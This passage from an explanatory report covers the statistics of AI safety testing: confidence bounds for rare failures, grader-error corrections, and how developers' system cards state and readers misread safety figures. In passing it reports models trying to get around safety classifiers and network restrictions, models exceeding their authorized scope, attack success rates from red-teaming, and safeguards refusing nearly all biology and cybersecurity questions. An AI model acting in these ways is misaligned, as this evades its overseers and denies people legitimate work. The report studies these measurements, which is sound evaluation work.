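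The paper's title limits the warning to tests with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but the simulated true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Safety scores cluster near 100%, where the accuracy of the normal approximation depends more on the number of failures than on the number of outputs. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the developer tests 10,000 outputs, the 95% interval from the normal approximation contains the true rate in about 93% of tests, little better than in the simulations with 100 questions. The interval lies entirely below the true rate, and so understates the danger, in 6.7% of tests, and lies entirely above it in only 0.7%. If the true rate is 0.01%, the interval contains it in only 63% of tests, mainly because 37% of tests have no failures and therefore give an interval of zero width.

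The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than Wilson's because it guarantees at least the stated confidence level, which Wilson's does not. After 10,000 outputs without a failure, Wilson's one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.027%. A model with a failure rate just above that would still have no failures in that test about 6.7% of the time, so the real confidence is 93% rather than 95%. The difference is small, but a developer that has promised "at least 95%" should use Clopper–Pearson. NIST's statistics handbook also gives exact binomial limits for cases with very few failures.

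Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which is calculated by assuming that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely and then updating on the test results. For 8 failures in 10,000, its 95% upper limit is 0.144%, the same as the Clopper–Pearson bound to three decimal places. The developer could then say that the failure rate is below 0.144% with 95% probability, which is how many readers misinterpret a confidence bound. This statement depends on the starting assumption, which the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't need.

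### Tests with no failures

When there are no failures, the exact bound has a simple formula. By the same reasoning as for the largest of *n* scores, all *n* outputs are safe with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ if the failure rate is *r*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound

*r*ᵤ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.00, and for small *r* the logarithm of 1 − *r* is about −*r*. So *r*ᵤ is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2018) applies the exact formula to industrial inspection. In its example, an inspector finds no defects in 250 items, and the exact bound is 1.191%. The rule of three gives 3/250 = 1.2%.

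A developer can also start with the claim it wants to make and calculate the sample size it needs. In the table below, the column for no failures has the same numbers as Wilks's method, because the largest score is in the safe range exactly when no output is unsafe. The other columns give the sample sizes needed to allow for some failures.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Outputs needed with no failures | With 1 failure | With 4 failures |
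|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% safe | 59 | 93 | 181 |
| At least 99% safe | 299 | 473 | 913 |
| At least 99.9% safe | 2,995 | 4,742 | 9,151 |
| At least 99.99% safe | 29,956 | 47,437 | 91,533 |

The smallest test requires 2,995 outputs with no failures, and good models often fail it. A model with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the maximum for a 99.9% claim, would pass only 22% of the time. The same model would pass 52% of the time if the test used 9,151 outputs and allowed up to 4 failures.

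A developer must not move from one column to the next after seeing a failure. Suppose it plans to stop at 2,995 outputs if all are safe, and otherwise to continue to 4,742 and accept one failure in total. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would pass at the first stage in 5.0% of tests and at the second in another 2.6%. The chance of wrongly approving a model at the limit is therefore 7.6% instead of the intended 5%. The developer can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance and reporting the bound for whatever number of failures it finds.

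Tests that find no failures are also poor for comparing models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a comparison between a base model and a version trained further on secure code. Two thousand attempts per model typically produce no failures, which gives each model's failure rate an upper bound of 0.15%. One model could still fail a hundred times as often as the other, so the result cannot show whether the extra training helped.

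### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far, "unsafe" has meant whatever the grader marks as unsafe. A claim about that grader's verdicts needs no correction. But readers usually want to know how many outputs a careful person would call unsafe, and a language model used as a grader can miss an unsafe output or mark a safe one as unsafe.

Two numbers describe how good the grader is. Sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of truly unsafe outputs that it marks unsafe. Specificity, *Sp*, is the share of truly safe outputs that it marks safe, so the false alarm rate is 1 − *Sp*. If the true failure rate is *r*, the share of outputs marked unsafe is, on average,

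*m* = *r* × *Se* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *Sp*).

The first term is the unsafe outputs that the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *r* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*r* = (*m* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a safeguard for models that accept audio, compares its language-model grader with human judgments on 500 responses. The grader caught 183 of the 186 responses that people considered unsafe, a sensitivity of 98.4%. But it flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so its specificity was only 86.3%. At that specificity, a model that never failed would appear to fail about 14% of the time. In all 43 false alarms, the model had begun with a clear refusal and then added harmless material on the same topic, such as why the request was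 dangerous.

The grader in the running example must have a far higher specificity, because it flagged only 0.08% of outputs. Suppose people checked its marks on 100 outputs known to be unsafe and 2,000 known to be safe, and found that it had flagged 90 of the unsafe outputs and none of the safe ones. Its estimated sensitivity is 90% and its estimated specificity is 100%, so the corrected failure rate is 0.08% / 0.9 = 0.089%.

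That estimate depends heavily on the 2,000 safe outputs. If the grader had wrongly flagged just one of them, the estimated specificity would be 99.95% and the corrected failure rate would be

(0.0008 − 0.0005) / (0.9 + 0.9995 − 1) = 0.033%.

If the grader had wrongly flagged two outputs, the formula would give −0.022%, which the developer would have to report as zero. A difference of one or two marks in the check can therefore change the estimated failure rate from slightly above the measured rate to zero.

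Even if the grader flags none of 2,000 safe outputs, the developer can conclude only that the false alarm rate is below 0.15%, with 95% confidence, by the formula for tests without failures. At that rate the grader would raise about 15 false alarms in 10,000 outputs, nearly twice as many as the 8 it flagged, so all 8 could be false alarms. The developer learns almost nothing new from the check, because the main test had already shown that the false alarm rate cannot be much above 0.144%.

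Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty from these checks. It uses the variance

[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*n*ₛ + *r*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*n*ᵤ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²,

where *n*ₛ and *n*ᵤ are the numbers of safe and unsafe outputs that people checked. To keep a perfect result from producing zero variance, the method adds one correct and one incorrect mark to each of the two checks, and makes a similar adjustment to the main sample. For the running example, with no false alarms in the check, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.18%. Without correction it ran from 0.035% to 0.158%.

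Effort is better spent on measuring specificity than sensitivity, because the variance multiplies uncertainty about specificity by (1 − *r*)², which is almost 1, and uncertainty about sensitivity by *r*², which is tiny. With one false alarm in 2,000 safe outputs, uncertainty about specificity would contribute about three times as much variance as the 10,000 marks. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%, people would have to check 29,956 safe outputs without finding a false alarm. They could grade all 10,000 test outputs themselves in about a third of the time.

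A solution that takes less work is for people to read the 8 flagged outputs and count the false alarms. Suppose they confirm 3 failures. If the sensitivity is exactly 90%, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 0.078% / 0.9 = 0.086%, and the developer can claim that at least 99.9% of outputs are safe. But the developer has estimated the sensitivity from only 100 outputs. To allow for this uncertainty and keep the combined confidence at 95% or more, the developer can use one 97.5% bound for the number of failures and another for the sensitivity. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.106%, slightly too high to claim 99.9%.

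A developer cannot find the unsafe outputs a grader missed by reading only the flagged ones. For tests without failures, ASTM's standard accounts for such misses by dividing the usual upper bound by the grader's sensitivity, provided there are no false alarms. With a sensitivity of 90%, the developer needs 3,328 outputs without a failure to claim 99.9%, rather than 2,995. ASTM allows this adjustment only when the error rates are well understood. Sensitivity is hard to establish because the unsafe outputs in a developer's collection are ones that a person or an earlier grader noticed, and the grader may do worse on those that are harder to notice. The developer could look for these by having people read a random sample of the outputs marked safe, but finding no failures in 2,000 of them would not rule out an unsafe rate of 0.15% among all outputs marked safe.

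### How well the corrections work

In simulations by Lee and colleagues, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true score, while intervals corrected for the grader's errors contained it close to 95% of the time. The simulated grader recognized 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and each test had 1,000 answers plus 200 that people had checked. They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The corrected 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That width may be acceptable for a win rate near 50%, but not for a failure rate near 0.1%.

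Since a correction needs people to check some outputs, the developer could instead estimate the failure rate from the people's marks alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when this gives a more precise estimate for the same number of human checks. On Chatbot Arena it did for all seven graders they tried, although the strongest was close to the point where correction would be equally precise. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, correcting GPT-4.1-mini's marks was more precise. When failures are rare, a grader must be very accurate for its corrected marks to be more precise than human marks alone. By their formula, at a failure rate of 0.1%, a grader that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe outputs must be right at least 99.9% of the time.

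Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine human and automated marks. People mark a random sample of outputs, and the developer computes the average difference between the grader's marks and the human marks. The developer then subtracts that difference from the grader's average on the large test, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. A refined version, PPI++, gives less weight to the automated marks when the grader is poor.

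Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples unless the grader is perfect. They also compared the methods on three sets of 414 to 494 human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and another model. Each method could use people's votes for only 10% of the comparisons, and the test was repeated over 1,000 random splits. For some graders and models, nominal 90% intervals from the raw marks never contained the true win rate. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always did, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which made them almost useless. Intervals from PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, contained the true win rate about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide.

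PPI++ requires people to check a random sample of the model's outputs, but in the running example, 2,000 random outputs would contain only one or two failures. Developers are therefore likely to add known unsafe outputs to the checked set. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased when the share of failures in the checked set differs from the share in the test, while the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased if the grader's error rates are the same in both. A developer that adds known failures should use Rogan–Gladen or weight the checked outputs to restore the original proportions.

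Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test of whether the failure rate is below a chosen limit. They calculate the share of outputs that the grader would flag if the failure rate were at the limit, then lower that share to allow for chance in both the main test and the human checks. In experiments with toxicity classifiers and a chatbot's responses, the method wrongly certified models about 5% of the time, as intended. With a good grader, it also passed more acceptable models than a test based on the human marks alone.

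Feng and colleagues' main simulation used a limit of 25%, and their method works less well for a limit of 0.1%. Suppose a grader's sensitivity is estimated at 90% from 100 unsafe outputs, and it raises one false alarm on 2,000 safe ones. Under the formula, a model would pass at the 0.1% limit only if the grader flagged at most 3 of 10,000 outputs. If the true false alarm rate is 0.05%, the grader will flag about 5 outputs even from a model that never fails, and such a model would pass only 27% of the time. If the check found no false alarms, the formula would make no allowance for uncertainty about specificity, because the error bar would again have zero width. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds instead.

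### Whether the grader's error rates carry over

Every correction depends on the grader making mistakes at the same rate on the test as in the human check. Assuming this saves developers a lot of human work, because they can check a grader once and reuse the result for each new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error can be when the assumption is false. It compares the answers of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw marks from two graders put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates increased the error, putting it 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, with 95% intervals that excluded zero.

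The graders were much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. A grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is 1 if the grader is perfect and 0 if it is useless. For one grader, this number was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by this number, so a small error in it can have a large effect. The PPI++ estimate, which used separate human checks for each model, at least put Gemma ahead correctly, but it overstated the lead at about 14 points. These were knowledge questions rather than safety tests, and Fiedler chose biology as a difficult case. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a grader's error rates measured on one model apply to its successor.

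A grader's accuracy depends on the prompts too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated safety graders with human marks on 6,442 outputs from adversarial tests, in which someone tries to trick a model into harmful answers. Developers usually validate such graders on fixed sets of ordinary harmful responses, where they agree closely with people, but attacks often produce distorted text that looks quite different. On these outputs the graders were, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip, and they greatly overstated how often the attacks succeeded. The graders' disagreements in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that error rates can also differ by subject, so a single sensitivity for a whole test suite could be wrong for every category in it.

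Fiedler recommends that evaluators report the grader's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, the number of outputs that people checked, and whether those outputs came from the model under test. For the running example, an honest report would give the raw count of 8 outputs marked unsafe out of 10,000. It would also give the upper bound of 0.144% on the rate at which this grader marks outputs unsafe, and the corrected interval of 0 to 0.18% for the rate at which people would mark them unsafe.

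## What do developers' reports state, and how are their intervals misread?

The main safety tables in the system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in mid-2026 give a percentage, sometimes with a ± figure, but not the number of unsafe outputs or the confidence level. Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17. The figures below show how developers report safety, but they don't describe the newest models.

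### The ± in Anthropic's tables

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 responded harmlessly to 96.65% (± 0.15%) of harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 99.20% (± 0.07%) with a near-final version of the claude.ai prompt. Anthropic later gave Fable 5.1 largely the same test, and both tests left out the production safeguards. Neither the table nor its caption gives a confidence level for the ±, and the discussion of the results refers only to "the margin of error".

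The level matters because a ± of one standard error gives an interval that contains the true rate about 68% of the time, while 95% confidence requires 1.96 standard errors. An entry in the September card for Fable 5.1 strongly suggests that Anthropic uses 95%. On claude.ai, Anthropic found that the model responded harmlessly to 99.98% (± 0.05%) of single harmful requests about child safety. At least one output must have failed, or the entry would read 100%. If exactly one of *n* outputs fails, the observed failure rate is 1/*n* and its standard error is almost exactly the same. With more failures, the standard error is smaller than the failure rate. The failure rate here rounds to 0.02%, so the rate and its standard error are each at most 0.025%. The ± rounds to 0.05%, so it is at least 0.045%, or 1.8 standard errors, which corresponds to a confidence level of about 93% or more. The usual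 95% level fits well, since one failure in 4,100 outputs would give exactly the printed figures.

If the ± does stand for 95% confidence, solving the normal approximation for *n* gives a rough number of outputs behind each entry:

| Test | Printed result | Outputs implied |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, harmful requests, no system prompt | 96.65% (± 0.15%) | 55,000 |
| Sonnet 5, harmful requests, claude.ai | 99.20% (± 0.07%) | 62,000 |
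| Fable 5, harmful requests, no system prompt | 96.94% (± 0.21%) | 26,000 |
| Fable 5.1, harmful requests, no system prompt | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 3,600 |
| Fable 5.1, harmful requests, claude.ai | 99.53% (± 0.08%) | 28,000 |
| Fable 5.1, child-safety conversations, no system prompt | 84% (± 6%) | 140 |
| Fable 5.1, suicide and self-harm conversations, no system prompt | 60% (± 14%) | 50 |

These numbers assume independent outputs, and rounding makes some of them uncertain by about 15%. Sonnet 5 has about twice as many outputs as Fable 5, probably because Anthropic pools runs with and without "thinking" (reasoning before the answer) for Sonnet models but runs Fable models only with it. The interval for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt is more than three times as wide as Fable 5's on largely the same test, and the higher failure rate explains only a small part of the difference. Either Anthropic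 used far fewer outputs for that entry or it calculated the interval differently.

Pooling two runs can make the ± too small. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.45% (± 0.46%) of requests with standard thinking and 99.06% (± 0.36%) with extended thinking. The pooled figure is 98.76% (± 0.29%), and its ± matches the formula for two independent runs, √(0.46² + 0.36²)/2 ≈ 0.29%. If both runs used the same prompts, they were not independent, and the ± for the wider population of similar prompts could be as large as 0.41%.

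The entries that look most certain have no ±. For conversations about suicide and self-harm on claude.ai, the September table gives 94% (± 7%) for Fable 5.1 and 100% with no interval for the older Fable 5. Fable 5.1's interval extends to 101%, which is impossible for a rate. Both this and the missing interval result from the normal approximation. If Anthropic used about 50 conversations for each model, Fable 5's failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The two models would then differ by three failures. If each failure were equally likely to come from either model, all three would come from the same model about one time in four.

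### Scores without an interval

The main safety table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists the share of outputs that were not unsafe, to three decimal places, in eight categories of disallowed content, but gives no ± figures or sample sizes. For extremism, three older models score 1.000 and the four newer ones score 0.925, 0.962, 0.981 and 0.981. The newer models' scores equal 49, 51, 52 and 52 divided by 53, rounded, so the test probably has 53 conversations. A perfect score on 53 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.5%.

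The gore scores are likewise consistent with a test of 65 conversations. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5.6 models perform similarly to their predecessors except on gore, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.800, the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol 0.708 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 0.585. Luna passed 14 fewer conversations than GPT-5.5, too many to attribute to chance. Sol passed 6 fewer, a gap that would be unremarkable between two separate random samples of 65. But Sol and GPT-5.5 presumably answered the same conversations, so to tell whether Sol is really worse, a reader would need to know which ones each model failed.

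Launch announcements can give even less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model exceeds its authorized scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra "in 0% of cases". The passage does not give the number of cases. The 95% upper confidence bound on Astra's failure rate would be 5.8% with 50 cases and about 0.6% with 500.

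A failure rate also needs a limit to be judged against. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would appear in 0.07% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conversation turns, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. It concluded that the model "meets our safety bar in this area" without giving a number for that bar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology evaluations. The new model scored higher than its predecessor but not high enough to cross Anthropic's risk threshold, and Mowshowitz asks what score would have crossed it. Unless someone has set a limit in advance, a developer has nothing to compare the upper end of an interval with, however accurately it is computed.

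### Taking the 95% as a share of outputs

The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 5 on claude.ai runs from 99.13% to 99.27%. The 95% refers to repetitions of the whole test. It does not mean that 95% of the model's outputs fall in this range, or that the model performs this well 95% of the time. The grader marks each output as either harmless or not, so every output scores 0% or 100% and none falls inside the interval.

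The mistake is easy to make because developers also publish 95% figures that are shares. When a safety filter stops Fable 5 from answering, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that "more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback at all". This means that in Anthropic's early data, the fallback occurred in fewer than one session in twenty. The figure resembles the content of a tolerance statement but has no confidence level. Material about the same model can therefore use "95%" for both a percentage of sessions and a percentage of hypothetical repeated tests.

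Developers sometimes mix up the two kinds of percentage themselves. To check its forecasts, OpenAI compared simulated user traffic with real traffic and plotted a band, which it correctly described as containing about 90% of the errors if the simulation were perfect. The caption then adds that any point outside the band has "less than 10% chance of being due to noise". But the 10% is how often a perfect simulation would produce a point outside the band. If the simulation were perfect, the chance that any such point was due to noise would be 100%. The caption goes on to give the correct meaning, "i.e. occurring if the simulation were perfect", but the first phrase is wrong on its own.

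### Taking an average as the rate for every prompt

A clear example of the second misreading involves the complement of Anthropic's 95% figure. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger on average in less than 5% of sessions. The Executive Brief ran the story under the headline *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, which turns an average over all sessions into a rate for one prompt. Anthropic made no such claim about "Hello", and the article's text reports the average correctly.

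Readers can infer almost nothing about a single prompt from the fact that safeguards interrupt less than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose 4% of sessions concerned biology or cybersecurity, and the safeguards interrupted all of those and no others. The average would be 4%, but most users would never see an interruption, and a virologist would see one every time.

Outside testers found a similar pattern. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that it refused about 35% of the tasks. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's average, because the testers' tasks differed from those of ordinary users. The testers also had to decide how to treat answers from the fallback model.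 Vals AI published one set of scores that included these answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

Averages can hide variation in harmful outputs, just as they do in the examples above of harmless requests that the safeguards blocked. On single harmful requests without a system prompt, Sonnet 5's overall harmless response rate was 96.65%. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, also without a system prompt, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 63% (± 10%). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because "appropriate" is a stricter standard than "harmless". Still, reading 96.65% as the model's minimum on every subject would be badly wrong for suicide and self-harm.

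Anthropic reports separate results in its cards for child safety, self-harm and several other areas. It also warns against comparing conversation scores between areas, because each area has its own grading criteria. The misreading happens when a reader or journalist applies the overall figure to a single case.

### Taking a test set for deployment traffic

OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic, and the difference can be large. On the deliberately difficult conversations in the GPT-5.6 card, Sol's outputs on sexual content were unsafe 5.2% of the time, about 74 times the 0.07% that OpenAI forecast for real conversations. Someone who applied the test result to ordinary traffic would expect about one unsafe output in 19 but, if the forecast is right, would find about one in 1,400.

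Here the test makes the model look worse than it would in use. Tests without production safeguards usually do the same, sometimes by a wide margin. On CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 tasks in which a model tries to reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Sonnet 5 succeeded on 52.7% at the first attempt with all safeguards off. With Anthropic's default mitigations on, it scored 0. SecureBio, which tests AI systems for biological risks, describes a similar contrast in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It asked several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra for help in evading biosecurity screening. An early variant without the separate biological filters rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, also without those filters, that refused every request. The configurations with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

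Readers make the opposite error when they treat a clean test result as a general property of the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* credits Claude Opus 4.5 with "complete resistance in computer use" because attackers' success rate on one benchmark stayed at 0% even after 200 attempts. That is a strong result against the attacks the testers tried, but complete resistance would also have to cover attacks they didn't try, including ones nobody had yet invented. The article is more accurate when it describes the model as the first to "saturate" the benchmark, meaning that the benchmark had become too easy to reveal any remaining weaknesses.

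A test result can quickly become outdated when a developer changes the product. According to the same article, outside testers found that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded up to 89% of the time at first, but less than 1% of the time after two weeks of patching.

Some readers take very high scores as a sign that a test is too easy. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls an earlier OpenAI model's score of 99.8% "way too high to represent a realistic test". *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* likewise calls Anthropic's evaluation on harmful requests saturated, after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78%, and turns to how often the model refused harmless requests. Both reactions are reasonable, because a score near 100% may reflect easy prompts as much as a safe model.

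Cards contain some figures from actual use. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that when it monitored internal use, it caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Using this rate doesn't require assuming that test prompts resemble real ones. But it describes use inside Anthropic, whose staff may give the model different work than customers give it, and it counts only the attempts that Anthropic caught.

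### Comparing models

Developers can fairly reply that they publish these intervals mainly to compare models, and that the intervals work well for that. Comparing two models takes much less evidence than making a claim about one model's failure rate. Suppose OpenAI had used only 20 cases for each model in its test of exceeding authorized scope, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 10 while GPT-6 Astra had failed none. If the models were equally likely to fail, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The 20 cases would establish that Astra is better on this test, but its own failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

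Anthropic's comparisons within one card are often informative too. Sonnet 5's harmless response rate without a system prompt was 1.06 percentage points below that of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. If the two results are independent, the margin of error on that difference is √(0.15² + 0.13²) = 0.20 points, so chance does not plausibly explain the drop. Anthropic traced most of it to conversations about illegal drugs, where harm-reduction advice sometimes included specific doses. In child-safety conversations on claude.ai, Sonnet 5 behaved appropriately in 96% (± 2%) and Sonnet 4.6 in 85% (± 4%), which is also well beyond the margin of error.

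The intervals also give sensible results when little difference is expected. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. With production safeguards off, they scored 96.94% and 97.09% on single harmful requests without a system prompt. The 0.15-point gap is about half the margin of error on the difference.

Such comparisons are reliable only if the test stays the same. Anthropic regularly updates its prompts and grading, and its captions warn that results for older models may differ from those in earlier cards. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model originally scored 97.84% on harmful requests. In the Sonnet 5 card, the same model scores 95.86% (± 0.24%), so its measured failure rate nearly doubled, from 2.16% to 4.14%. Headline scores in successive cards fell from 99.78% for Opus 4.5 to 96.65% for Sonnet 5. Part of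 this apparent decline in safety may come from changes to the test, since Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances in the Mythos Preview card.

An update can even reverse a ranking. The June and September cards both compare Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 on harmful requests on claude.ai:

| Model | June card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 99.20% (± 0.07%) | 99.20% (± 0.07%) |
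| Fable 5 | 98.51% (± 0.14%) | 99.54% (± 0.07%) |

In June, Sonnet 5 had the lower failure rate by 0.69 points, more than four times the ± on the difference. By September, Fable 5 had the lower rate by 0.34 points, more than three times the ± on that difference. Both differences were far too large to be sampling error, which is all the ± figures covered. A customer choosing the model with the lower failure rate would have picked Sonnet 5 in June and Fable 5 in September.

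## Does a high average mean that almost every prompt is safe?

A failure rate is an average over prompts, and models with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose a uniform model has a 0.1% chance of failing on each prompt, while a concentrated model always fails on 0.1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both give safe outputs 99.9% of the time, but they differ in their per-prompt failure probabilities, the chance that a model gives an unsafe output each time it answers a given prompt.

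### Two models with the same average

A test with one output per prompt cannot distinguish these models. A randomly drawn prompt produces a failure with probability 0.1% under either model, so the number of failures in 10,000 outputs follows the same binomial distribution, and the developer would compute the same confidence intervals. In Miller's variance formula, Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²], all the variance is in the second term for the uniform model and in the first term for the concentrated model, but the sum is 0.000999 for both.

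Asking the same question repeatedly separates them:

| | Uniform model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 10 tries of a random prompt | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tries of a random prompt | 63% | 0.1% |
| Prompts with a failure probability above 0.05% | all | 0.1% |
| Prompts with a failure probability above 1% | none | 0.1% |

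The 63% is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, and it applies to every prompt. A refusal from the uniform model is therefore weak protection against someone who keeps regenerating the response. With the concentrated model, regenerating never produces an unsafe output on 99.9% of prompts, but anyone who learns one of the other prompts can get an unsafe output every time.

A developer can find out which of the two models fits better with relatively few extra runs, by rerunning the prompts that failed. In the running example, 8 of 10,000 prompts produced an unsafe output. If the developer ran each of those 8 another 100 times, about one of the 800 new outputs would be unsafe under the uniform model, and all 800 would be under the concentrated model. Real AI models are likely to fall in between. A prompt's chance of being in the failing group is proportional to its failure probability *x*, so the failure rate in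 the reruns estimates E[*x*²]/E[*x*], from which the developer can work out Var(*x*).

### What the average implies about single prompts

A developer that wants to make a promise about prompts could aim to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of prompts have a failure probability below a limit *L*. This is a tolerance statement about the population of prompts, and the measured quantity is each prompt's failure probability.

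A high average supports a weak version of the claim that almost every prompt is safe. If 1% of prompts had a failure probability of *L* or more, the average failure rate would be at least 0.01 × *L*. In the running example, the upper bound on the average failure rate is 0.144%, so *L* can be at most 14.4%. The 10,000 outputs therefore show that at least 99.85% of outputs are safe, but only that at least 99% of prompts fail less than 14.4% of the time.

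Testing more prompts once each would not help much. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the limit cannot fall below 10% however many prompts the developer tests this way, because a model that fails 10% of the time on 1% of prompts, and never on the others, would produce the same results. To get a lower limit, the developer has to test some prompts more than once.

### Observed rates are not the true probabilities

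To use Wilks's bound, the developer would take the highest failure probability among 299 random prompts, but it can observe only how often each prompt failed in a limited number of tries. If a prompt is run ten times and all ten outputs are safe, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%. With 100 outputs, all safe, the bound falls to 3.0%.

The observed rates are also a misleading measure of how much prompts differ. The uniform model has the same failure rate on every prompt, but with ten outputs per prompt, it would fail once on about 1% of prompts and never on the other 99%. A developer who took these rates at face value would wrongly conclude that 1% of prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest are perfectly safe.

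The psychologist Frederic Lord studied this problem in the 1960s, using people who had each answered only a few test questions. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) worked out how fast the error shrinks. If each person answers *K* questions, the error in the distribution of observed rates is of order 1/√*K*, and adding more people cannot remove it. Maximum likelihood finds the distribution of true probabilities that best explains all the counts together, which reduces the error to order 1/*K* when *K* is small. But no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4*K*), which is 2.5 percentage points for ten outputs per prompt. Such a guarantee has to cover every possible distribution, including ones spread from 0 to 100%, so the error for a model that rarely fails should be much smaller.

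### Sampling prompts, then outputs

A developer can support the claim without estimating any single prompt's probability:

1. Draw *n* prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run each prompt *K* times.
3. Count the prompts that fail at least *c* times, with *c* fixed in advance.
4. Find the limit *L* at which a count this low would occur in only 5% of tests, if 1% of prompts had failure probability *L* and the others never failed.

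The fourth step assumes the case that is hardest to detect, because any other population with at least 1% of prompts at or above *L* would tend to produce a higher count. The same worst-case argument appears in *Exact confidence intervals for the mixing distribution from binomial mixture distribution samples* (Basu, Brill and Yekutieli, 2023), as part of a more general method that makes no assumption about how the probabilities are spread. The paper's motivating data come from 844 cancer patients. Surgeons had removed some lymph nodes from each patient and counted the malignant ones. Each patient corresponds to a prompt and each node to an output.

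Suppose the developer runs 1,000 prompts 100 times each, and no prompt fails three or more times. The limit is then 1.9%. A prompt that fails 1.9% of the time has a 30% chance of failing at least three times in 100, so the chance that a random prompt is in the bad 1% and fails at least three times is 0.3%. The chance of finding no such prompt among 1,000 is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. With the uniform model, no prompt would fail three or more times in 86% of tests. If the developer instead ran 100,000 different prompts once each, for the same total number of outputs, the uniform model would fail about 100 times and the limit would be about 12%.

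If the model never fails during the test, however, it is better to use more prompts. These designs all use 10,000 outputs:

| Prompts × outputs per prompt, no failures | Limit for 99% of prompts, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 3.5% |
| 500 × 20 | 4.4% |
| 100 × 100 | no limit below 100% |

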